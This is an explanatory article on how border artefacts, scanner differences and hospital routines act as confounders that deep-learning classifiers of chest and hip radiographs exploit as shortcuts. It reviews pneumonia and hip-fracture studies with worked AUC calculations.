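# Confounding signals at the edges of radiographs and their use by deep-learning classifiers

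## How signals that are not anatomy come to lie at the edges of a radiograph

A radiograph is the picture that X-rays leave on a detector after passing through the body. Over the past decade, researchers have trained deep-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to detect conditions such as pneumonia or a broken hip in radiographs. But radiographs also contain things that are not part of the patient, most of them near the border, such as letters for left and right, printed words, the edge of the X-ray beam and black bars that software added afterwards. Many of these differ between hospitals, or between the X-ray room and the ward, so they correlate with disease when one place has more sick patients than another.

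A feature of this kind is a *confounder*, which is associated with the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. The hospital of origin is the standard example. A confounder becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model uses it to make its prediction. Not every confounder becomes a shortcut, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from determining which ones a model has used.

### From the bedside to the archive

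When a patient on a ward is too ill to stand, a radiographer wheels a mobile X-ray machine to the bed, slides a flat detector behind the patient's back and sends the beam through from the front. This beam direction, or *projection*, is called anteroposterior (AP). A healthier patient would walk to the X-ray room and stand with the chest against the detector, so that the beam entered from the back. This projection is called posteroanterior (PA). The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* (last revised in 2022 and amended in 2023) makes the upright PA view the standard and allows a sitting AP view for adults who cannot stand.

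Before the exposure, the radiographer narrows the beam to the chest, which is called *collimation*. The College asks for a rectangular beam that covers the lungs from their tips to their lower corners, limits exposure of the rest of the patient and does not extend past the detector. According to *A radiographic criteria checklist to determine reasons for errors*, a study of shoulder imaging, collimation reduces scattered radiation in the picture, lowers the dose and prevents some mistakes when software later analyses the grey levels. The detector receives almost no X-rays outside the rectangle. These unexposed areas would appear white, so display software commonly blackens them, which leaves the chest inside a dark frame with straight edges. The more tightly the radiographer closes the shutters, the wider the frame. If the detector lay crooked behind the patient's back, the frame is crooked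 too, with dark wedges in the corners. An old film scanned at an angle can have the same wedges, and so can a digital image rotated to straighten the spine.

The *laterality marker* is an L or R that shows which side of the body is which. It is needed because a mirrored chest image can look normal, and a surgeon misled by one may drain the wrong lung. Traditionally, according to the online reference Radiopaedia, the radiographer places a lead marker beside the patient, within the area to be exposed. Lead stops X-rays, so the letter appears bright white against the black of the surrounding air. Under the British guidance, the Society and College of Radiographers' *Use of anatomical side markers* (2014), every image should have a marker in the primary beam unless circumstances are exceptional, and letters that staff type on afterwards are a backup. The society affirmed this in 2024.

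The marker has to lie inside the beam and should not cover anything a doctor needs to see. On a well-collimated chest image, that leaves a narrow strip between the skin and the edge of the beam, which is why markers appear at the border. They are not always placed there. In *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022) found some markers very close to the knee and some overlapping its tissue.

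The American College of Radiology wants each image to bear a permanent record of the facility, the patient's name and number, the side, the patient's position, and the date and time. Digital systems store much of this in the file's header, a block of data separate from the picture, but some also appears in the pixels as *burned-in text*, such as a date, an institution's name, or the word PORTABLE. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, gathered radiographs from 39 centres in seven countries and built software to remove letters and markers. In their test of the software, only 8.9% of the images had nothing to remove.

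### From the archive to the network

Our bedside radiograph is now in a hospital archive, with a marker, a dark frame and perhaps a printed word. Before researchers can use it, someone has to hide whatever identifies the patient. Software for this searches the pixels for text, tries to read it and covers any it classifies as sensitive. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on medical image de-identification warns that a burned-in date and time on a chest X-ray can be very hard to see, so some text presumably remains.

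Covering text at the edge of a radiograph can also leave a signal there. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes how software laid black or white boxes over identifying features in Mayo Clinic images for MAIRA-X, a system that drafts chest X-ray reports. A box hides the words but still shows their position and approximate length, both of which may be typical of one scanner or hospital. Quinsten and colleagues described the same problem with side markers. They wanted a network to tell left knees from right knees by the bones. Radiographers usually put the R on the patient's right and the L on the left, so the position of a black rectangle over the marker would still reveal the side. Quinsten and colleagues therefore cropped the training images until no marker was in view.

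Cropping can itself leave a signal if only some images are cropped. In *Silicodata*, a dataset for detecting the lung disease silicosis, the images from conventional film were cropped to remove identifying details. If the digital images kept their borders, the framing of the chest distinguishes film from digital images and therefore correlates with anything else that differs between the clinics that used film and those that used digital.

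The last step before a radiograph enters the network is to change its shape. Most classifiers take a square input of fixed size, often a few hundred pixels across, and radiographs are usually rectangles. An engineer can stretch the image, cut a square from the middle, or add black bars, called *padding*, until the sides match. The original image's proportions determine the width of the bars, and those proportions depend on the detector and on any earlier crop. Stretching distorts the anatomy by an amount that depends on the same proportions. Cutting from the middle removes much of the border and sometimes part of the patient. MAIRA-X's predecessor used a central crop. Sharma and colleagues switched to resizing the whole image to 518 pixels to keep the full course of catheters and tubes, which also keeps more of the border.

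Selby and colleagues' pipeline found surplus border to crop on 4,319 of 7,556 radiographs (57.2%).

### Why the traces follow the sick

Markers, frames and text matter for diagnosis only because they don't fall on images at random, and the clearest reason they don't is the mobile machine. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* lists the patients it is for: those who are critically ill or unstable, are on life support, can't be moved, or have just had chest surgery or major trauma. Any feature that distinguishes portable images from those taken on fixed machines therefore also separates, on average, sicker people from healthier ones.

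Markers differ in just this way, at least at one hospital. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) checked 400 images from a women's and children's hospital in Adelaide. Lead markers appeared on 22% and digital ones on 72.3%. Of the 23 mobile examinations, 12 lacked a marker, against 10 images from 174 patients in the X-ray department. According to the audit, the patients who need mobile X-rays are the sickest in the hospital. The mobile sample is small, however, and its images came from a different detector system. They were cropped to the exposed field when transferred to the hospital's viewing platform, so some markers may have been cut off. A classifier could use a missing marker as a sign of a sicker patient whether a radiographer forgot it or a computer removed it.

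After the audit, the hospital gave every radiographer two sets of personal lead markers and hung a spare set, without initials, on each mobile machine. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) then examined 421 images taken at the same hospital in 2016 and 2017. Lead markers alone met the best-practice standard on 23.5% of images from the department and on none of the 56 portable ones. Nearly all the portable images now had a digital letter. Within about three years, the sign of a ward image had changed from no marker to a typed marker. A model that had learned to identify ward images by their missing markers could no longer have done so, even at the same hospital.

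Scanner manufacturers use different fonts, default text positions and detector shapes, and hospitals have their own rules about what to print and where. A large collection mixes all of these. The Mayo Clinic images used for MAIRA-X, all from a single institution, came from scanners by 19 manufacturers and from 126 ordering departments. A specialist centre sees more serious disease than a walk-in clinic, so if its images have a distinctive border, that border predicts disease. Researchers have shown that networks can learn to recognise the hospital an image came from.

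File headers often lack the information developers would need to correct for these signals by balancing portable and fixed images before training. Selby and colleagues found that the description field named a projection in only 56.5% of 22,274 files, and Sharma and colleagues found the view position missing from most of theirs. A developer may therefore be unable to look up information that a network can detect from a word in the corner of the image.

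### How a network turns pixels into a score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are *convolutional networks* (CNNs). A CNN receives a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. The first layer slides a small window over the grid, often 3 by 3 pixels. At each position it multiplies the nine numbers by nine weights, together called a filter, adds them up, and sets negative results to zero. This produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights, such as a bright edge above a dark one. A layer has dozens of filters. The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps, combining edges into corners and strokes, and later layers combine those into shapes the size of a rib or a letter R.

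At the end a common design averages each of the last feature maps over all positions and combines the averages into one number:

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Here $f_k(i,j)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $N$ is the number of positions, $w_k$ is the weight of that map, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The result $p$ is the network's score for a finding such as pneumonia. ResNet-34, the network in the knee study, ends this way.

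Training adjusts the weights. Each image has a label $y$, which is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. The penalty for a wrong score is $-\log p$ when $y=1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ when $y=0$, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. How much the penalty changes with the value at one position of a feature map follows by differentiation:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{penalty}}{\partial f_k(i,j)}=(p-y)\,\frac{w_k}{N}$$

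The right-hand side does not depend on $i$ or $j$. The same rule therefore sets the weight of a filter that responds to a letter in the corner and one that responds to clouded lung, based on how well each filter's response correlates with the label. The label is a single number for the whole image, and the program has no information about where the lungs are or that disease is supposed to be in them. A crisp white letter, nearly identical from image to image, seems if anything easier to learn than a faint shadow that looks different in every patient.

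### How a shortcut shows up in a test, or doesn't

Researchers usually grade such a classifier by its *AUC* (or AUROC, for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

Suppose that 70% of the images with pneumonia and 30% of the images without it contain the word PORTABLE. Given a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, a classifier that responds only to this word ranks them correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ties with probability 0.42. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, which would look like a modest but real ability to find pneumonia.

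An *internal test*, on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, would not expose the shortcut, because the word PORTABLE goes with the disease there too. An *external test*, on images from other hospitals, might. If the second hospital prints PORTABLE on everything, or on nothing, every pair ties and the AUC drops to 0.5. The knee study included an internal test on later images from the University Hospital in Essen, mostly from Siemens and Agfa scanners, and an external test on images from a neighbouring hospital with Canon scanners. An external test will still miss a shortcut that rests on a habit both hospitals share, and sick patients get bedside X-rays nearly everywhere.

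Recent results suggest that projection acts as a shortcut. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, trained a classifier on 112,120 chest radiographs and designed it so that they could split each decision into a few components. One component tracked projection. The AUC was 0.88 on test images whose projection fitted the usual pattern for their diagnosis, and 0.66 on those whose projection ran against it. Some of that gap may arise because patients who are well enough to stand may have milder, less visible disease. Another component tracked rotation of the film, which leaves dark wedges in the corners. Rotation was a possible confounder in the data, but they found that the classifier did not rely on it.

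This doesn't show that the classifier got the projection from the border. A bedside AP view makes the heart look larger, and a network could use that instead. Selby and colleagues trained a network on untouched radiographs to recognise frontal projections, and its accuracy fell significantly when they removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on text-free images stayed accurate. This experiment links printed text to projection, and a separate one, on other data, links projection to disease. Some models probably use text to infer projection and then projection to predict disease, but neither study tested that.

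A *saliency map* is a heatmap of the image regions that an explanation method identifies as contributing to a prediction. Quinsten and colleagues made theirs by occlusion, moving a square patch of 48 pixels across the image in steps of 8 and recording how the prediction changed. The maps highlighted the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, and the lower end of the thigh bone. They made maps for eight images and advised caution in interpreting them. A *localisation step* is any procedure that finds the relevant body part and restricts the classifier to it, by cropping, by masking (blanking out everything else) or by training on lesions that experts have marked. It is the obvious remedy for signals at the border, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

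### Outside the patient and outside the organ

Part of the reason is that "the edge" covers two regions. Some pixels lie *outside the patient* and show no anatomy, such as the pixels of the lead R in the air beside the shoulder. Others lie *outside the organ* and show a part of the body that is not under diagnosis, such as the shoulder blades on a chest image being checked for pneumonia. The American College of Radiology wants the patient positioned so that the shoulder blades do not cover the lungs, which is easy for someone standing at the detector but hard for someone propped up in bed. The position of the shoulder blades can therefore reveal the projection even without text or a marker.

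Cropping a radiograph to the outline of the body removes the R marker but leaves the shoulder blades. Removing those too requires a tighter crop or a mask along the lungs, which risks cutting off disease at the lung's margin. If a network still scores well with the lungs blanked out, that does not show it used markers, because plenty of anatomy remains, some of it medically informative.

Cropping cannot remove signals in scanner noise and contrast, which spread over the whole image. For the X-ray room, the College's guidance calls for 120 to 150 kilovolts and a grid that absorbs scattered rays. For adults at the bedside, it gives 70 to 100 kilovolts when there is no grid. This changes how bone stands out against lung throughout the image. Software then adds sharpening or noise suppression that generally differs by vendor. Selby and colleagues measured average differences in grey levels between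 manufacturers. The differences shrank once they applied the grey-scale conversion stored with each image, though they did not report that the differences disappeared.

The border of a radiograph can also affect how the anatomy inside it appears. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* describes how processing software counts the densities in an image and uses that count to set the contrast of the whole image. If the software treats part of the collimated frame as anatomy, the grey levels of the lungs change too, and cropping out the frame afterwards does not reverse the change.

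## Pneumonia across three hospital systems

Recognising a hospital by its image borders or scanner helps a network detect a disease only if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, so the hospital system was strongly associated with the label. To their knowledge, nobody had yet tested whether networks that read radiographs work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data.

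Part of the gap in pneumonia rates is real, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The rest comes from the labels. At Mount Sinai, software labelled images from the radiologists' written reports and counted an image as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), lists a check of this software against 122 hand-labelled reports. People had marked 41 of them, about a third, as pneumonia, so the high rate was not mainly a software error. But because the standard was looser, a network could have gained from recognising Mount Sinai even if the patients there had been no sicker than those at the other sites.

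### What happened when two hospitals were pooled

The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs. Zech and colleagues shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both training and test data, and all the Indiana images served as an external test for this part of the study. The AUCs were as follows.

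| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other, but their results in Indiana did not differ significantly from their internal results. The jointly trained network's score fell the most, from 0.931 on the pooled internal test to 0.815 in Indiana.

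The network scored 0.931 only when the test set combined images from the two training hospitals. The bottom row of the table shows that it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so Indiana was if anything its best single site, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. This suggests that the lower score at Indiana does not reflect a good classifier failing at a new hospital.

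The false alarms follow the same pattern. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. On the pooled set, it correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia. It cleared 23.4% on NIH images alone and 23.0% in Indiana, so a doctor at NIH would have seen about the same performance as one in Indiana, not the pooled result.

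### A model that knows only the hospital

After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a model that scored each image using only the average pneumonia rate of the hospital it came from. All Mount Sinai images therefore received the same score, which was higher than that of any NIH image. The model had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

This figure can be worked out by hand. Let $a$ be the share of all positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of all negative images that come from NIH. Now draw one positive and one negative image at random. The model ranks them correctly if the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, which has probability $ab$. It ties if both are from the same hospital, and a tie counts half. In the remaining case it is wrong. So

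$$\text{AUC}=ab+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big]=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

The AUC is the mean of the two shares. The test set held 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 from NIH. At the overall pneumonia rates, that makes about 2,869 positives and 5,519 negatives from Mount Sinai, and 265 positives and 21,797 negatives from NIH. Then $a$ is 0.915, $b$ is 0.798, and their mean is 0.857. The small difference from 0.861 probably arises because the Mount Sinai test images had slightly more pneumonia than the hospital's collection as a whole. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply a rate of about 35.7%, which brings the calculation to 0.86. (If every positive came from one source and every negative from another, a danger in merged COVID-19 collections, $a$ and $b$ would both be 1 and so would the AUC.)

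The network trained only on NIH images reached 0.773 on this pooled set, well below a rule that uses no image at all.

The same calculation helps to explain the reported pooled AUC of 0.931. With the Mount Sinai rate at 35.7%, about 73.7% of random pairs consist of a positive from Mount Sinai and a negative from NIH. Another 18.2% are pairs within Mount Sinai, where the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805, and 6.5% are pairs within NIH, where it had an AUC of 0.733. If the network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, its pooled AUC would be 0.737 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 = 0.931. Other rankings could give the same total, but the network must have ranked the positive higher in about 98% or more of the pairs with a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative.

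A network that looked only for illness might still rank Mount Sinai's patients higher, because they were older (63 years on average against 47) and far more of them had fluid around the lungs (46.1% against 11.9%). The networks trained at a single hospital give a rough idea of how much this could account for, since neither could learn the differences between hospitals. By the same calculation, the NIH network ranked about 80% of these mixed pairs correctly and the Mount Sinai network about 90%. Training on both hospitals raised this to nearly 100%, while performance within each hospital hardly changed. The natural explanation for the increase is that the network learned to recognize the hospital.

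### Changing the gap and nothing else

Zech and colleagues also tested this by experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. In the balanced set both hospitals had a rate of 5%, and in the most extreme sets one had 9.9% and the other 0.1%. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients with the same split, and then on patients from Indiana. The last column below applies the formula $(a+b)/2$ to each split.

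| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC | AUC from the hospital alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as internally. As the rates moved apart, in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. In the most extreme sets, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.76, higher than the network trained on equal rates achieved by reading the radiographs.

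The rise in internal scores is strongly supported, since every unbalanced set scored significantly above the balanced one. The evidence for the fall in Indiana is weaker. Zech and colleagues compared each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, and that difference grows if the internal score rises while the Indiana score stays the same. The intervals for the Indiana scores overlap widely, from 0.552 to 0.730 in the worst case and from 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced one, because all are based on the same 39 positive images. Still, all four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one, in the expected order on each side. A network that can lower its training penalty by recognising the hospital probably learns less about lungs.

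Later work on larger collections supports this. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest radiographs from one hospital, then from two, and tested them on images from both hospitals each time. They split the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this accuracy in 43% of 108 settings, even though the test included images from that hospital.

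To find out why, Compton and colleagues separated the images that a hospital shortcut would get right (sick patients at the hospital with more disease, healthy patients at the other) from those it would get wrong. If a network only got better or worse at reading radiographs, accuracy on both sets should rise or fall together. In 37 of the 47 settings where the worst group lost accuracy, accuracy rose on the images that suited the shortcut and fell on the others. The extra data often reduced accuracy for pneumonia but almost always improved it for an enlarged heart. They suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network has less need to use signs of which hospital an image came from.

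Equalising the disease rates had worked in the 2018 experiment, but it proved less dependable when Compton and colleagues tested it. It often helped, although in some settings the balanced network had lower worst-group accuracy than networks trained on data from one or both hospitals without balancing.

### Where in the image the hospital shows

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each radiograph came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). They then made saliency maps of 100 NIH radiographs to find which regions of the image indicated the hospital.

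The last feature maps of DenseNet-121 form a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each centred on a different part of the radiograph. Ordinarily the network averages the cells before it scores the image. For the maps, Zech and colleagues scored each cell by itself:

$$P(\text{NIH}\mid i,j)=\frac{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}+e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{Mount Sinai}}}+e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{Indiana}}}}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the weighted sum of the feature values in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, with one set of weights for each hospital. The result is the probability the network would assign to NIH if all 49 cells had the same feature values as this one.

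The corners contributed especially strongly, and on individual images the brightest spots lay over the metal laterality markers. Yet on average 35.7 of the 49 cells in an image each gave NIH a probability of at least 95% on their own, with counts ranging from 21 to 49. Zech and colleagues concluded that the network did not need the markers, since most regions of the image contained signs of its origin. They suggested that these signs might come from differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

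That inference assumes that a cell in the middle of the grid reports on the middle of the radiograph. Whether it does depends on the cell's *receptive field*, the area of the input that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in pixels:

$$r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. A stride of 2 halves the grid, so one step sideways in every later layer covers twice as many pixels of the original image.

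DenseNet-121 has four blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers, according to the layer tables in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) and *DenseNet for Breast Tumor Classification in Mammographic Images* (2021). Each layer contains one 3-by-3 filter, which extends the receptive field (the area of the image that can affect one position in the network's final grid) by one step in each direction. In the first block a step covers 4 pixels, so the block adds 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 pixels to the field's width. The later blocks work on coarser grids and add 192, 768 and 1,024 pixels. The opening filter and the pooling add another 38, and with the starting pixel the total width is 2,071 pixels.

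Because the radiograph was 224 pixels wide, each of the 49 cells could respond to the whole image. The hospital prediction at a cell over the heart might therefore have depended on an L in the corner.

A cell gives most weight to the pixels near its centre. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels reach the cell by many more paths through the network than distant ones. In one network with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the area with real influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it. That was a different network, trained on street scenes, but even 150 pixels would span two-thirds of the width of these radiographs. Neighbouring cells would therefore share most of what they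 respond to, so the count of 35.7 cells can't be read as a count of separate places that reveal the hospital.

Removing pixels before the network receives them avoids this problem. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, did so with four public collections, including the NIH images. They took 100,000 radiographs from each, stored them in the same format at the same size, and trained networks to identify which collection each image came from. They report F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of a collection's images that the network identifies) and precision (the share of images it assigns to that collection that belong there). Random guessing among four equally large collections would score about 25 out of 100.

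The best network scored 99.28 on images cropped to a box around the lungs, with black patches covering the top corners. It still scored 98.96 when everything except the lungs, the heart and the large structures between them was blanked out. Even line drawings of the organs' outlines, with no grey levels, produced a score of 88.62. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another analysis of the same four collections, also reports strong site-specific signatures that a network learns easily.

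Zech and colleagues were therefore very likely right that a radiograph contains signs of its hospital well away from the border, although their maps could not establish this. The outlines suggest that some of these signs are differences between the patients or in how they stood or lay. Others may be traces of the compression originally used for each collection, which converting the files to a common format would not remove.

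It is therefore unclear how much the pneumonia network relied on the edges. It used the hospital as a cue, and markers in the corners made the hospital easy to recognise, but the network could also recognise it in many other ways. Zech and colleagues did not retrain the network on images without borders, so it is unknown how much of the 0.931 score would have remained.

### Shortcuts within one hospital

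Training and testing at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable radiographs taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 inpatient test images and all 449 emergency ones.

The researchers found the reason for the perfect score only afterwards, when they inspected the images by eye. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted greys, so air appeared white. Those images also had distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. The text is a signal at the edge, while the inversion changes every pixel. Either would be enough for a perfect score, and the experiment can't show which one the classifier used.

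Even perfect recognition of the department may help little with diagnosis, though. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), but the emergency department supplied only 2,235 of the 31,076 portable images whose department was on record. With these numbers, the formula for a hospital-only model gives an AUC of about 0.51 for a network that used only the department, which is barely better than guessing.

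Whether the scan was portable at all matters more. If the published rates count images, about 40% of those 31,076 portable scans were positive for pneumonia, compared with roughly 17% of the other Mount Sinai scans. Predicting pneumonia only from whether a scan was portable would therefore give an AUC of about 0.60.

In his essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech looked for this shortcut in a network trained only on NIH images. He used the same 7-by-7 grid, but compared the probability of disease in each cell with the average rate in the data, so that a cell could count for or against the diagnosis. In one patient with an enlarged heart, the heart counted toward the diagnosis, but so did the word PORTABLE and the L marker. In another, scanned on a fixed machine, the area around the marker counted against the diagnosis.

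The pneumonia examples were worse. The network gave one patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, which is low in absolute terms but put the image at the 97.5th percentile of the data. The suspicious area was in the lower right lung, but the network counted two of its most worrying parts against pneumonia. The strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the image. In a second image, at the 88th percentile, the network again counted the abnormal part of the upper right lung against the diagnosis, and it counted the word PORTABLE, the markers and the edges in favour.

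These heatmaps are the most direct evidence in this work that a diagnostic network used the border, but they come from a handful of images that Zech selected. He warned that the highlighted regions may be wider than the feature responsible, and the receptive field of DenseNet-121 makes this problem more serious than his warning suggests. The NIH files did not record which scans were portable, so he couldn't check how closely the word "portable" correlated with pneumonia.

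Zech expected a shortcut of this kind to keep working in an external test, because hospitals everywhere follow the practice that creates it. The published study gives a similar example from inside the chest. Many NIH patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, the treatment for it. A network that learned to find the tube could score well at any hospital that treats such patients but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

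A later experiment suggests that the portable shortcut may worsen predictions at other hospitals after all. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier penalised during training for encoding the projection, which in adults largely separates bedside scans from standing ones. This classifier predicted pneumonia at outside hospitals better than a standard network.

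## Hip fractures, scanners and hospital routines

A patient who has fallen and cannot stand is usually X-rayed through the emergency department on an urgent order, while a patient with a worn joint comes by appointment and may be imaged on a different scanner in the same hospital. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much a network can gain from these differences. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai system and trained their models on 17,587 of the images, only 572 of which had a fracture label.

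The researchers also had 19 other facts about each image. Five concerned the patient: age, sex, body mass index, whether the doctor's request mentioned pain, and whether it mentioned a recent fall. The other 14, which they call hospital process variables, included the department, the scanner, the date, the priority of the order and the technician. The two groups overlap, since a recorded symptom can partly reflect how staff fill in forms. Patients with a fracture were less likely than others to have pain on record, presumably because the request gave the fall as the reason.

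The image model was simpler than the one in the pneumonia study. The researchers shrank each radiograph, padded it to 299 by 299 pixels and ran it through Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, whose filters they did not retrain. They condensed the resulting 2,048 numbers per image into ten *principal components*, the weighted sums that capture the most variation between images. They then fitted a logistic regression to these components for each variable they wanted to predict.

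All 20 variables, fracture included, proved predictable from the image at better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority of the order and 0.78 for the fracture. (The perfect score covers only the two commonest scanner models, because the researchers reduced every variable to two values.)

Nobody knows which parts of the image revealed the scanner. The researchers gave every image the same average brightness and the same spread of grey levels, which removes the crudest differences between machines but leaves text, borders and sharpening. The padding, which varied in width, may even have made the scanner easier to identify.

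They then compared the image with the records as a source of information about fractures.

| Information given to the model | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient data | 0.79 |
| Process data | 0.89 |
| Patient and process data | 0.87 |
| Image and patient data | 0.86 |
| Image, patient and process data | 0.91 |

A model that received only the hospital's handling of the patient, and no radiograph, predicted fractures better than the model that received the radiograph.

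### Matching the test set

The image model might have detected broken bones, or only the circumstances in which people with broken bones are X-rayed. To separate the two, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set and left the model as it was. They kept all 207 fracture images and replaced the 5,763 images without a fracture with about 200 that resembled the fracture cases on paper. They measured resemblance by Gower's distance, which averages the differences between two records over all $K$ variables:

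$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k(i,j)$$

For a number such as age, $d_k$ is the difference between the two patients divided by the range in the data. For a category such as the scanner, it is 0 if the two patients have the same value and 1 if they don't. For each fracture image in turn, the researchers picked the closest unused image without a fracture.

Suppose one scanner took 80% of the images with fractures and 30% of those without. By the formula for a hospital-only model, a model that responds only to the scanner has an AUC of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. After perfect matching by scanner, that scanner accounts for 80% of both groups, and the model's AUC falls to (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. A model that responds to the fracture keeps the same AUC, because the matched patients still have intact hips.

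The AUCs below come from the published study. The other two columns come from its preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018).

| Patients without a fracture matched on | AUC | Fractures caught | Intact hips cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| All patient data | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
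| Patient and process data | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

The share of fractures caught hardly changes because every row uses the same fracture images, which get the same scores. AUC falls because false alarms increase. The model flagged 49 of 209 randomly chosen intact hips and 128 of 204 fully matched ones. An intact hip X-rayed in the same circumstances as a broken one tended to get a similar score.

For this particular model, that is convincing evidence of shortcuts. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, which leaves room for a slight ability to see fractures. (It may be somewhat too narrow, because the 411 images came from only 186 patients.)

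The result does not identify the shortcut, though. Matching on symptoms happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners, so even the fall to 0.67 may be partly a scanner effect. Nor can the result show whether the model recognised a scanner by the border of its images or by their grain. The researchers mention obscuring the pixels that identify a device, but they chose matching instead.

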